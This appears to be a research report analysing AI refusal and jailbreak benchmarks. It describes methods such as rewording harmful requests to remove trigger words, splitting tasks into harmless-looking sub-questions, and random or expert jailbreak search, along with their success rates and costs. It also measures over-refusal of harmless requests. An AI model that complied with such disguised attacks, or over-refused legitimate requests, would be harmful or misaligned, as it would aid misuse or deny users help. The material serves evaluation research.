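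Studies disagree about whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing difficult harmless ones in 32 models. Two years later, Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between over-refusal and harmful help in 21 open-weight models, with a correlation of −0.03. Some models did badly on both measures, such as Airavata, a small Indian model that refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. The corresponding rates for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.8% and 0.2%.

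The two studies' results do not directly contradict each other, because their methods differed. Cui and colleagues included commercial models and used harmless requests chosen because several leading models refused them. They also counted refusals of harmful requests, whereas Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, and a model can avoid giving a harmful answer without refusing. With only 21 models, a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction would also fit the newer result. But that result does rule out a correlation as strong as the one found in 2024, at least for these models. A high refusal rate can therefore reflect good judgment or indiscriminate caution, and a reader needs the over-refusal rate to tell which.

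### How much the benchmark and the judge matter

Hasan and Biswas collected more than 7 million answers on four benchmarks and had two language models judge them. The same model's results differed widely between benchmarks, even with the same settings and judge. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench, 12.4% of those in XSTest and 0.2% of those in ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements about social groups. Airavata's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refused, was 40.7% on OR-Bench but 1.6% on XSTest.

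Averages within a benchmark also hid large differences. On ToxiGen, Airavata gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful prompts overall but to 9.0% of those about people with mental disabilities.

The choice of judge hardly affected measured over-refusal. The two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, and for Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen the rates were 8.6% and 8.7%. For harmful answers, the correlation was only 0.36. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers to ToxiGen's harmful prompts was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. Both rates are small, but the tenfold difference between them is larger than many of the differences between models that developers advertise.

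The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave indirect help or surrounded the help with warnings. Adding a second judge reveals the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because the judges apply different standards of harm. Testers would first have to agree on a standard. The harmful-answer correlation may also be unstable partly because many models rarely gave harmful answers, so a few borderline cases can change a model's rate severalfold.

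### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Evaluators often combine several tests into one score. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) collects five benchmarks and reports results for 24 models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

The newest such score comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a Safety Index with five components: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The first four draw on public tests. The company wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, identified with help from industry partners, and leaves out subjects such as bias,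 where the right response is a matter of judgment.

A model that refused everything would get the top score if only refusals counted, so Artificial Analysis also measures how often each model answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The final score is a mean of the two rates that gives refusals more weight.

Changing that weight can change which model scores higher. The following example, including its weights, is invented and uses a weighted average. Model A is cautious, and Model B is more selective about what it refuses.

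| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with 2/3 weight on refusals | Score with 9/10 weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 70% | 88.7 | 95.2 |
| Model B | 90% | 95% | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 | 90.0 |

With two-thirds of the weight on refusals, Model A scores (2 × 98 + 70) / 3 = 88.7, which is below Model B. Model A moves ahead once refusals have more than about 76% of the weight. At 90%, a model that refuses everything scores almost as well as Model B. The two separate rates would be more useful to someone worried about misuse, because they show that Model B helps with five times as many harmful requests as Model A. The two-thirds weighting still ranks Model B higher because it does better on harmless requests.

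The index also tests proprietary and open-weight models differently. Artificial Analysis sends requests for proprietary models to the developer's own service. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, reasoning that the test should reflect what a motivated person could do. This is sensible for measuring misuse, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But a gap in scores between a proprietary model and an open-weight one may then come from training, from filters around the proprietary model, or from both. A hospital that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters can't use the score to judge how safe its product is.

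### Safe partial answers

The Safety Index still sorts its results into refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but developers have been moving away from that division. Many models now respond to a doubtful request with a safe partial answer, which helps with the harmless part and omits the dangerous detail. Cui and colleagues give an example from OpenAI in which a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. Since a refusal would let down an honest owner and a full manual would help a thief, a useful answer could describe warning signs and ways to protect the stock without explaining how to avoid getting caught.

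Giving a partial answer makes sense because a prompt rarely shows who is asking. If a model can only refuse or comply, its response depends on an inference about the person's intentions, and either choice will be wrong for some people. A partial answer makes a wrong inference less harmful.

Partial answers make a refusal rate harder to interpret. If two models each receive 100 harmful requests, one might refuse 95 and give harmful help with five, while the other refuses 60, gives safe partial answers to 39 and gives harmful help with one. The first model has the higher refusal rate but gives harmful help five times as often. GPT-6 Luna may resemble the second model, since it has a low refusal rate and few attacks on it succeed.

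Graders also classify the same partial answer differently. String matching counts it as a successful attack because it contains no apology. Xie and colleagues count it as a refusal if nothing in it substantially helps with the harmful request. Hasan and Biswas give it a separate label, "safe compliance". Training a model to give more partial answers could therefore make its refusal rate fall, rise or stay the same, depending on the grader.

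Measures such as OpenAI's safe completion rate avoid this problem but introduce a harder one, because someone must decide how much detail is too much. The two judges in the 2026 audit disagreed most about indirect and heavily qualified help, and partial answers will often look like that. Benchmark designers have mostly avoided the difficulty by choosing requests with no innocent use. Mazeika and colleagues removed requests that people might make for either good or bad reasons, such as writing encryption code, which both security engineers and extortionists need. This makes grading easier, but readers can learn little from the scores about requests where the harm depends on who is asking.

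## Do the test requests resemble what people with harmful aims write?

The requests in the best-known test sets mostly don't resemble what people with harmful aims write. Most requests in AdvBench and HarmBench state a harmful aim outright. When two researchers had the requests reworded to remove the alarming language, the share that got harmful help from ten models rose from about a tenth or less to about four-fifths or more. People with harmful aims can also split a task into several questions that each look innocent, which a test of single requests will miss. Direct requests are still worth testing, because some models comply even with those.

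### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. TSA's scores for officers' conduct may have been accurate, but they would have had poor construct validity as a measure of how many weapons got through. Similarly, a tester could grade every answer correctly and still learn little about resistance to misuse.

To be realistic, a refusal benchmark should contain requests like those written by people who want harmful help. Its results should also agree with those of other tests of refusal, which is called convergent validity. If two refusal benchmarks rank the same models in very different orders, either they define refusal differently or at least one of them measures something else. A benchmark's results should also be fairly independent of tests of other things, which is called discriminant validity. A refusal benchmark that ranked models in the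 same order as a maths exam would probably be measuring general ability.

### The wording of AdvBench and HarmBench

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined the content of AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used data sets that later sets such as StrongREJECT partly reuse. Both authors work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers and could benefit from the conclusion that existing data sets are poor. They published their prompts and settings, so other researchers can repeat the study.

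They argue that a real attacker hides the aim, words the request carefully and writes something unlike an everyday prompt. To check whether the test requests fit this description, they listed the 40 most common words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the two sets. Many were what they call "triggering cues", which are either alarming in themselves, such as "steal", or ordinary words that together signal a bad purpose, such as "without getting caught".

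Someone who expects a refusal has reason to leave out such blunt phrases, though some people presumably ask outright, especially on impulse. Golchin and Wetter did not compare the test requests with a sample of real harmful conversations, so the word counts show that the requests are blunt but not how much they differ from what people with harmful aims write.

The study's evidence on duplication is firmer. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to score how similar each pair of requests was in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had at least one near-copy at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99. For comparison, they ran the same check on school maths problems, using a sample the same size as each benchmark. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. HarmBench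 had far fewer duplicates at that threshold, but its 16% was still higher than the 3.5% in the matching maths sample.

Near-duplicate requests make a benchmark score look more precise than it is. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. If a model treats near-copies alike, the margin of error on its AdvBench score is about 1.6 times what 520 separate requests would give. Repetition also gives extra weight to some subjects, such as bomb-making, which accounts for 24 requests.

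### Results without the trigger words

Golchin and Wetter then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request to remove the trigger words while keeping the aim and the relevant details. They gave the original and rewritten requests to ten models, and GPT-5.1 also judged the answers. An answer counted as a successful attack if it was unsafe and, for rewritten requests, also usable in the real world. The table gives the attack success rates for seven of the models and the mean for all ten.

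| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
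| Grok 4 (fast, non-reasoning) | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Mean of all ten | 3.9% | 87.5% | 10.6% | 79.1% |

The researchers had developed their method on these two sets, so they also tested it on 288 requests from StrongREJECT. The mean rate of harmful help rose from 3.5% on the original requests to 88.1% on the rewritten ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate on the rewritten requests, at 74.0%, up from 1.0% on the originals.

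A model's score on the original requests was also a poor guide to its score on the rewritten ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the best result on HarmBench's original wording and had the two worst results after rewriting. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two scores works out to about −0.1 on HarmBench and 0.2 on AdvBench. Ten models are too few to measure the correlation precisely, but a buyer could have learned little from these models' original scores about which would do best on the rewritten requests.

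### How much the rewriting study proves

The rewriting changed more than the trigger words, so removing them may not account for the whole rise. Golchin and Wetter did not test requests that were rewritten just as heavily but kept the trigger words, which would have been a useful control.

The grading is also less certain than its agreement with human experts suggests. Three experts labelled 100 of the answers, and their majority verdict on safety matched GPT-5.1's in 90% of cases, whereas pairs of experts agreed with each other only 82% of the time. But one verdict was much more common than the other, so a judge that always gave that verdict would also have matched the experts often. Golchin and Wetter also turned reasoning down or off where they could. OpenAI relies on reasoning to help its newer models apply its policies, so models that reason at length might do better.

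It is also unclear whether a model should refuse a request that no longer shows a harmful aim. The judge knew the original aim, but the model saw only the rewritten text. If an honest person could plausibly have written the same text, refusing it would be over-refusal. Some of these failures may therefore be unavoidable for any model that sees only a single prompt. Someone with a harmful aim would still get the help, so the product would need another safeguard to stop them.

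Other research is divided on whether models react to harm or to wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports the view that wording matters. It found that, among harmless requests, the ones models refused were closer in the models' internal representations to wording left over from harmful training examples than the ones they accepted. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that refusal in small open-weight models depended mainly on how harmful a request was and less on alarming vocabulary. Both could be true, since a model might recognise harm in a blunt request and miss it in a carefully worded one.

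Golchin and Wetter also suggest that developers' private tests probably rely on similar trigger words. They argue that developers had judged these models reasonably safe, yet all the models did badly on the rewritten requests. This is plausible but indirect evidence, because the researchers did not see the private tests.

### Harmful aims spread over innocent-looking requests

Even a carefully worded test request usually contains the whole harmful task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that real misuse is often spread over many requests. They cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had used ChatGPT beforehand, and his reported questions included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which would not raise suspicion on its own.

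Brown and colleagues say that existing tests cannot measure this kind of misuse, for two reasons. One is that many of the tasks are too easy. If a web search or an unrestricted open-weight model can already do a task, a refusal by a stronger model protects nobody. What matters is uplift, or how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other means available to them. Brown and colleagues calculate it as

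uplift = r(attack) − r(weak)

where r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the help of a strong, safeguarded model, and r(weak) is the share that a weaker, unrestricted model completes alone. On HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, most of the models they tried scored above 80% under a simple jailbreak, including fairly weak ones. There is little room left to measure uplift on such requests.

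The other reason is that models readily answer many of the harder questions. WMDP is a large multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with weapons and cyberattacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions, so an attacker would have no safeguard to get past. This may no longer hold for newer models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions.

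To fill the gap, Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a method for producing hard questions that models refuse. "Stateful" defences take a user's earlier requests into account. The team had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidate questions based on WMDP. They narrowed these to 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer, then to 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused, and finally to 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong. They also produced some cybersecurity questions. When they started instead from standard jailbreak requests like those in HarmBench, they got no questions that were both hard enough and refused.

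They asked seven models the 50 biology questions directly, with four kinds of jailbreak, and by splitting each task into smaller questions that looked harmless. The table shows the share of questions for which the attacker got the correct answer.

| Model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Spread over smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
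| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right, assuming the new ones kept WMDP's four options. Some models scored far below that when asked directly because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The direct and jailbreak results were most misleading for GPT-5. It refused nearly everything asked directly and held up fairly well against jailbreaks, but it answered 48.3% of the smaller questions, and the attacker then got about half of the full questions right. Spreading the task across smaller questions made much less difference with o3-mini, which had answered most of the questions anyway.

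These results come from only 50 questions, which Brown and colleagues selected partly because Claude models refused them. That selection partly explains Claude's low direct scores. Brown and colleagues also treated the answers that models agreed on as correct, rather than having an expert judge them. Choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a biological attack, so the figures show a gain in knowledge rather than completed misuse.

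Brown and colleagues also tested whether a filter could spot the smaller questions, using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard safety classifier that read one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on the smaller questions and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of each, it reached 0.76 and 0.89. Looking across a user's history raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, although an attacker who anticipated this defence could cause many more false alarms. A developer's ability to link requests to one user may therefore matter more against this kind of misuse than how often its model refuses, and a refusal benchmark does not test that ability.

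### Whether refusal benchmarks agree with one another

If refusal benchmarks all measured the same thing, they would rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models, grouped the remaining 48 by what each was supposed to measure, and calculated rank correlations between them.

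Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, agreed fairly consistently, but refusal benchmarks often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. A model near the top of one refusal ranking could be in the middle of another. The average correlation between benchmarks in the same group was 0.29 higher for abilities than for safety. The gap was wider among models released from October 2024 onwards (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak older models do not explain it.

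Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the refusal benchmarks are badly made. Refusal may have several parts that vary separately, as when a model is strict about weapons and lax about fraud. Each benchmark might then be sound, but none would measure refusal as a whole. Strong agreement between the benchmarks would not have shown that they were accurate either, because several share requests or a blunt style and could all be wrong in the same way.

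A benchmark's scoring format also affects how it ranks models. The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, a refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests with written answers. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because part of a refusal score depends on the type of test rather than on refusal. Other safety benchmarks partly track general ability, which is a separate problem for the figures that developers publish.

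Refusal and over-refusal, by contrast, appear to be distinct. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. This suggests a weaker trade-off than Cui and colleagues found in 2024 and a stronger one than Hasan and Biswas found in 2026. The correlation was −0.51 among the older models and −0.30 among the newer ones. Developers may be getting better at avoiding the trade-off, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

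### The gap between a score and a real outcome

Even if the test requests were realistic, a refusal rate would not be an estimate of harm. In their review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues describe how designers use a set of prompts to represent "safety", then a number to represent the model's behaviour on those prompts. Meaning can be lost at each step. They found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results, so a trivial lapse counted as much as a dangerous one. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Only 34% explicitly stated the gaps in their coverage, such as possible real-world harms they left out. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

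The reviewers also worked through an example that shows how much other information is needed to estimate harm from a benchmark score. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright tests. To estimate what such failures might cost a medium-sized platform, the reviewers also needed the share of queries that attempt this misuse (about 1%), the number of queries per year (3.6 million), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%) and the average damages (about $31,600). Multiplying the five numbers gives roughly $14,000 a year, which the reviewers present only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. Four of the numbers came from outside the benchmark, and nobody has good values for most of the equivalent numbers for an attack with a biological weapon.

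Yu and colleagues recommend drawing test prompts from large collections of real chatbot conversations and checking invented prompts against them. This would address the main weakness of AdvBench and HarmBench, but it would also raise privacy problems, and few outsiders can access the most relevant conversations.

### The case for simple fixed tests

Blunt, unchanging requests are useful for catching regressions, which are things that used to work but no longer do. Suppose a model gives harmful help with two of 200 requests before an update and with 20 of the same 200 afterwards. The update has almost certainly damaged something, even if no criminal would write those requests. If the tester had changed the requests between the two runs, it would be much less clear whether the update or the new requests caused the increase.

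Fixed requests also let different testers compare models on equal terms, provided they use the same grader and settings. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend recording the exact versions of the model, the instructions and the grader. But the comparison is valid only for requests of that kind, and the changes in model rankings in Golchin and Wetter's study are a good reason not to extend it to attackers who word their requests carefully.

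A simple test also checks for a minimum level of resistance, which some models still lack. With HarmBench's original wording, the fast version of Grok 4 gave harmful help with 36% of requests, Qwen2.5 7B with 21.5% and Gemini 3 Pro with 11%. People could misuse models that fail this often without disguising their requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also passed Desai and colleagues' check for saturation, which required the best model to beat the median model by at least 5% of the scale. But many of the 53 models were small or old, so passing does not show that these benchmarks can still distinguish between the leading models.

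A bad result on such a test is therefore much more informative than a good one. The tests are also cheap and open to anyone. For the harder alternative, Brown and colleagues needed 4,800 candidates to produce 50 biology questions, which they share only under controlled access because of what the questions contain.

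## How well do high refusal scores hold up against persistent attempts?

High refusal scores hold up well for some products and very badly for others, and the scores alone do not show which. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave harmful help with one of 360 direct requests. The testers then tried 1,500 jailbreaks on both. More than 200 worked reliably on Gemini, and none on GPT-5.6 Sol.

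### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt to get harmful help succeeds with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a model that refuses 99% of the time (p = 1%), this formula gives the 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (k = 100). The table shows other cases.

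| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Raising a refusal rate from 90% to 95% doubles that number, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by ten. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore matter more than larger ones lower down.

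Repeated attempts are often not independent. A model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again, so repeating the question helps an attacker less than a formula that assumes independence would imply. But an attacker can also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent four models each of 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks ten times, without any jailbreak. A model failed on a request if any of its ten answers gave harmful help. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing on each try would have failed on about 34 requests. Claude Fable 5 failed on none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on one each, and Grok 4.5 on 15. Repeating a request therefore almost never got harmful help from the first three models.

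All 17 failures came from the half of the requests that used technical language and mostly left the harmful aim unstated, rather than the half where the aim was plain. This fits Golchin and Wetter's finding that models refuse bluntly worded requests much more reliably. When the researchers asked Grok 4.5 to classify the same 360 requests, it blocked the request or labelled it harmful in all but one case, so the models did not simply miss the harm.

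### Skill and luck in a public competition

Serious attackers vary their approach, and competitions show how much the results then depend on the person. Gray Swan, a security company, pays prizes to people who get AI models to break their rules. Its public record of tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, lists 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, succeeded even once.

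It is unclear which contest these totals cover. They appear with the entry for Hazard Hunt, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, but they cover 26 models and that entry lists 24. They may include models that Gray Swan left out of the ranking, or they may include another contest.

The totals work out to about 1,260 attempts per person. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, the probability of someone failing all 1,260 would be less than one in a million billion. Nearly everyone would then have succeeded at least once, but about three-quarters of the participants never did.

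Unequal effort probably explains part of this, since many people who join an online contest send a few messages and leave. If every participant had stopped after about 11 attempts, the formula would give roughly the observed share of people with no break. The average was more than a hundred times that number, so effort could be the whole explanation only if a small group made nearly all the attempts.

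Differences in skill could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 people make 100 attempts each, and 25 of them succeed on 11.2% of their attempts while the other 75 never succeed. The overall break rate is again 2.8%. At that rate, the formula predicts that 94 people will succeed at least once, but only the 25 skilled people do. The average overstates the success rate of most of the group and greatly understates that of the skilled people, who matter most.

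Successes also tend to cluster. Participants with at least one break averaged about 133 breaks each, presumably because a technique that works once often works again on another request or model. Gray Swan also counts every user message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that ends in a break adds nine failures and one success, though to an attacker the whole conversation is one success.

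These totals don't show the separate effects of effort, skill and clustering. Even so, they are a good reason not to put an average break rate into the formula and read the result as one person's chance of success. A low success rate among ordinary users is also less reassuring when techniques can spread, because an unskilled person may only need to copy what a skilled one has published.

Getting past a model's refusals does not always take technical skill. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the best performer in the company's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become fairly competent without years of experience. Fredrikson also said that testing agents now takes much more technical expertise than fooling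 a chatbot did, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

### Chemical and biological safeguards

In Hazard Hunt, the break rate per attempt also varied widely by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan also runs separate benchmarks that use jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons, in single messages and in longer conversations. It draws on attacks from its competitions and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Each benchmark covers 54 models. The table gives the break rates for three recent models and the number of attempts that would give an even chance of at least one break if attempts were independent.

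| Model | Chemical: break rate | Attempts for an even chance | Biological: break rate | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 50 | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 30 | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 12 | 6.2% | 11 |

Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards, the weakest of these, still block nearly 94% of attacks, which might look respectable in a system card. But someone sending Gray Swan's attacks at random would have an even chance of getting past them within 11 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra resists chemical attacks about four times as well, but an even chance would still take only 50 attempts, which a patient person could make in a day if nobody suspended the account.

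The conversion is rough because a model's failures may come mostly from a few techniques. Someone who knew one of them might need only one attempt, while others might keep failing indefinitely. Cisco (2026) attacked several leading models over multi-turn conversations and found that success rates for a single family of attacks could differ between models by about 80 to 89 percentage points. It warns that a model's average can hide such differences and recommends monitoring each kind of attack separately, even for models with low averages.

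### The price of a reliable bypass

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works repeatedly. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Such a jailbreak is much more useful to an attacker than a lucky answer, because most harmful projects involve more than one question.

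The researchers assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined techniques at random to make 1,000 of these, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500 by hand. Testing every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the team worked in three stages:

1. They tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and kept it for that model and domain if at least half succeeded.
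2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests from the domain, again requiring success on half.
3. They ran the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 of the domain's requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 75%.

| Model | Direct requests that got harmful help | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one by random search |
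|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

On direct requests alone, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro look equally safe. Grok 4.5 looks somewhat worse, with about 96% of requests getting no harmful help in ten tries. The jailbreak tests show a gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini that is far larger than the gap between Gemini and Grok.

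The expert's results are a second sign of how much skill matters. Against Gemini, 1.8% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. Against Grok, the shares were 6.3% and 77%. The two sets had very similar patterns of success across models and domains, so the expert mostly did better against the same weak points. None of the expert's jailbreaks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the expert had not tailored the set to any one model, and someone who focused on a single product might do better.

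### What the dollar figures include

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For the two models with none, the researchers calculated a statistical lower bound of about $14,000. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 such candidates work. The bound is what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak if the true rate were just under that limit. It does not show that one exists, or that a cleverer search would cost as much.

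An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost in a more demanding way:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

The more demanding calculation includes the cost of the roughly 100 attempts needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. It also adjusts for near-copies, because ten variants of one technique are closer to one weakness than to ten. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the more demanding calculation gives $206. The figure rises to $954 if the attacker fully tests every candidate instead of screening them cheaply first. The models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed their assumptions, so it is more trustworthy than any single price.

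These prices exclude the labour of building the toolkit, so a novice with $58 and no software could not expect the same result, though an expert might need less. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful. The true number of working jailbreaks was probably higher than reported, because in a check against 600 human labels, the automated grader missed about 24% of real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of failures as successes. The grader checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether the instructions would have worked.

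The results also varied by domain. No jailbreak was universal in biology for any of the four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch announcement's statement that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested" is therefore easy to misread. Filters outside the model may explain part of the difference. Google's interface blocked nearly all of the direct biology requests before Gemini could answer, but none of the cyber requests. Filtering direct requests cannot explain all of the difference, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol also held up in chemistry, where its interface blocked almost no direct requests.

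The model with the weakest safeguards may matter more for misuse than the average model. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one product can try another. Strong safeguards on Claude do little to stop a person who can get equally good help from Grok, although they still protect against misuse of capabilities that only Claude has.

### The gap at its widest

In November 2026, FAR.AI researchers tested the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after one simple bypass (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). On direct requests alone, it looked about as safe as the models that withstood FAR.AI's July tests.

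Kimi is an extreme case, but models commonly do worse under jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, graded 39 systems on ordinary safety tests and again under jailbreaks. Thirty-five received a lower grade for jailbreak resistance, including six that dropped two grades, and none received a higher one.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, though researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. But the developer of an open-weight model can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, warns that a shared jailbreak can therefore enable misuse of those copies indefinitely, including by people with little skill. A high refusal rate on direct requests to such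 a model does almost nothing to stop someone who has seen the jailbreak.

### How the effort needed has changed

The best-protected products have become much harder to break. When Gray Swan opened its arena in September 2024, contestants could break every company's models fairly easily. Fredrikson told Kahn that testers could often break open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever testers could usually break them within about a day. He says developers have since made their models substantially more robust. Gray Swan works for several of those developers, so he is not impartial, but other testers report the same trend.

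The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart. Expert testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle to a casual user, but not to a determined group with the right skills. The institute's testers had still found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

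FAR.AI got a similar result when it worked with OpenAI on GPT-5. Its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that the new safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3, but that the testers still got past all the real-time safeguards. OpenAI dealt with that weakness before release.

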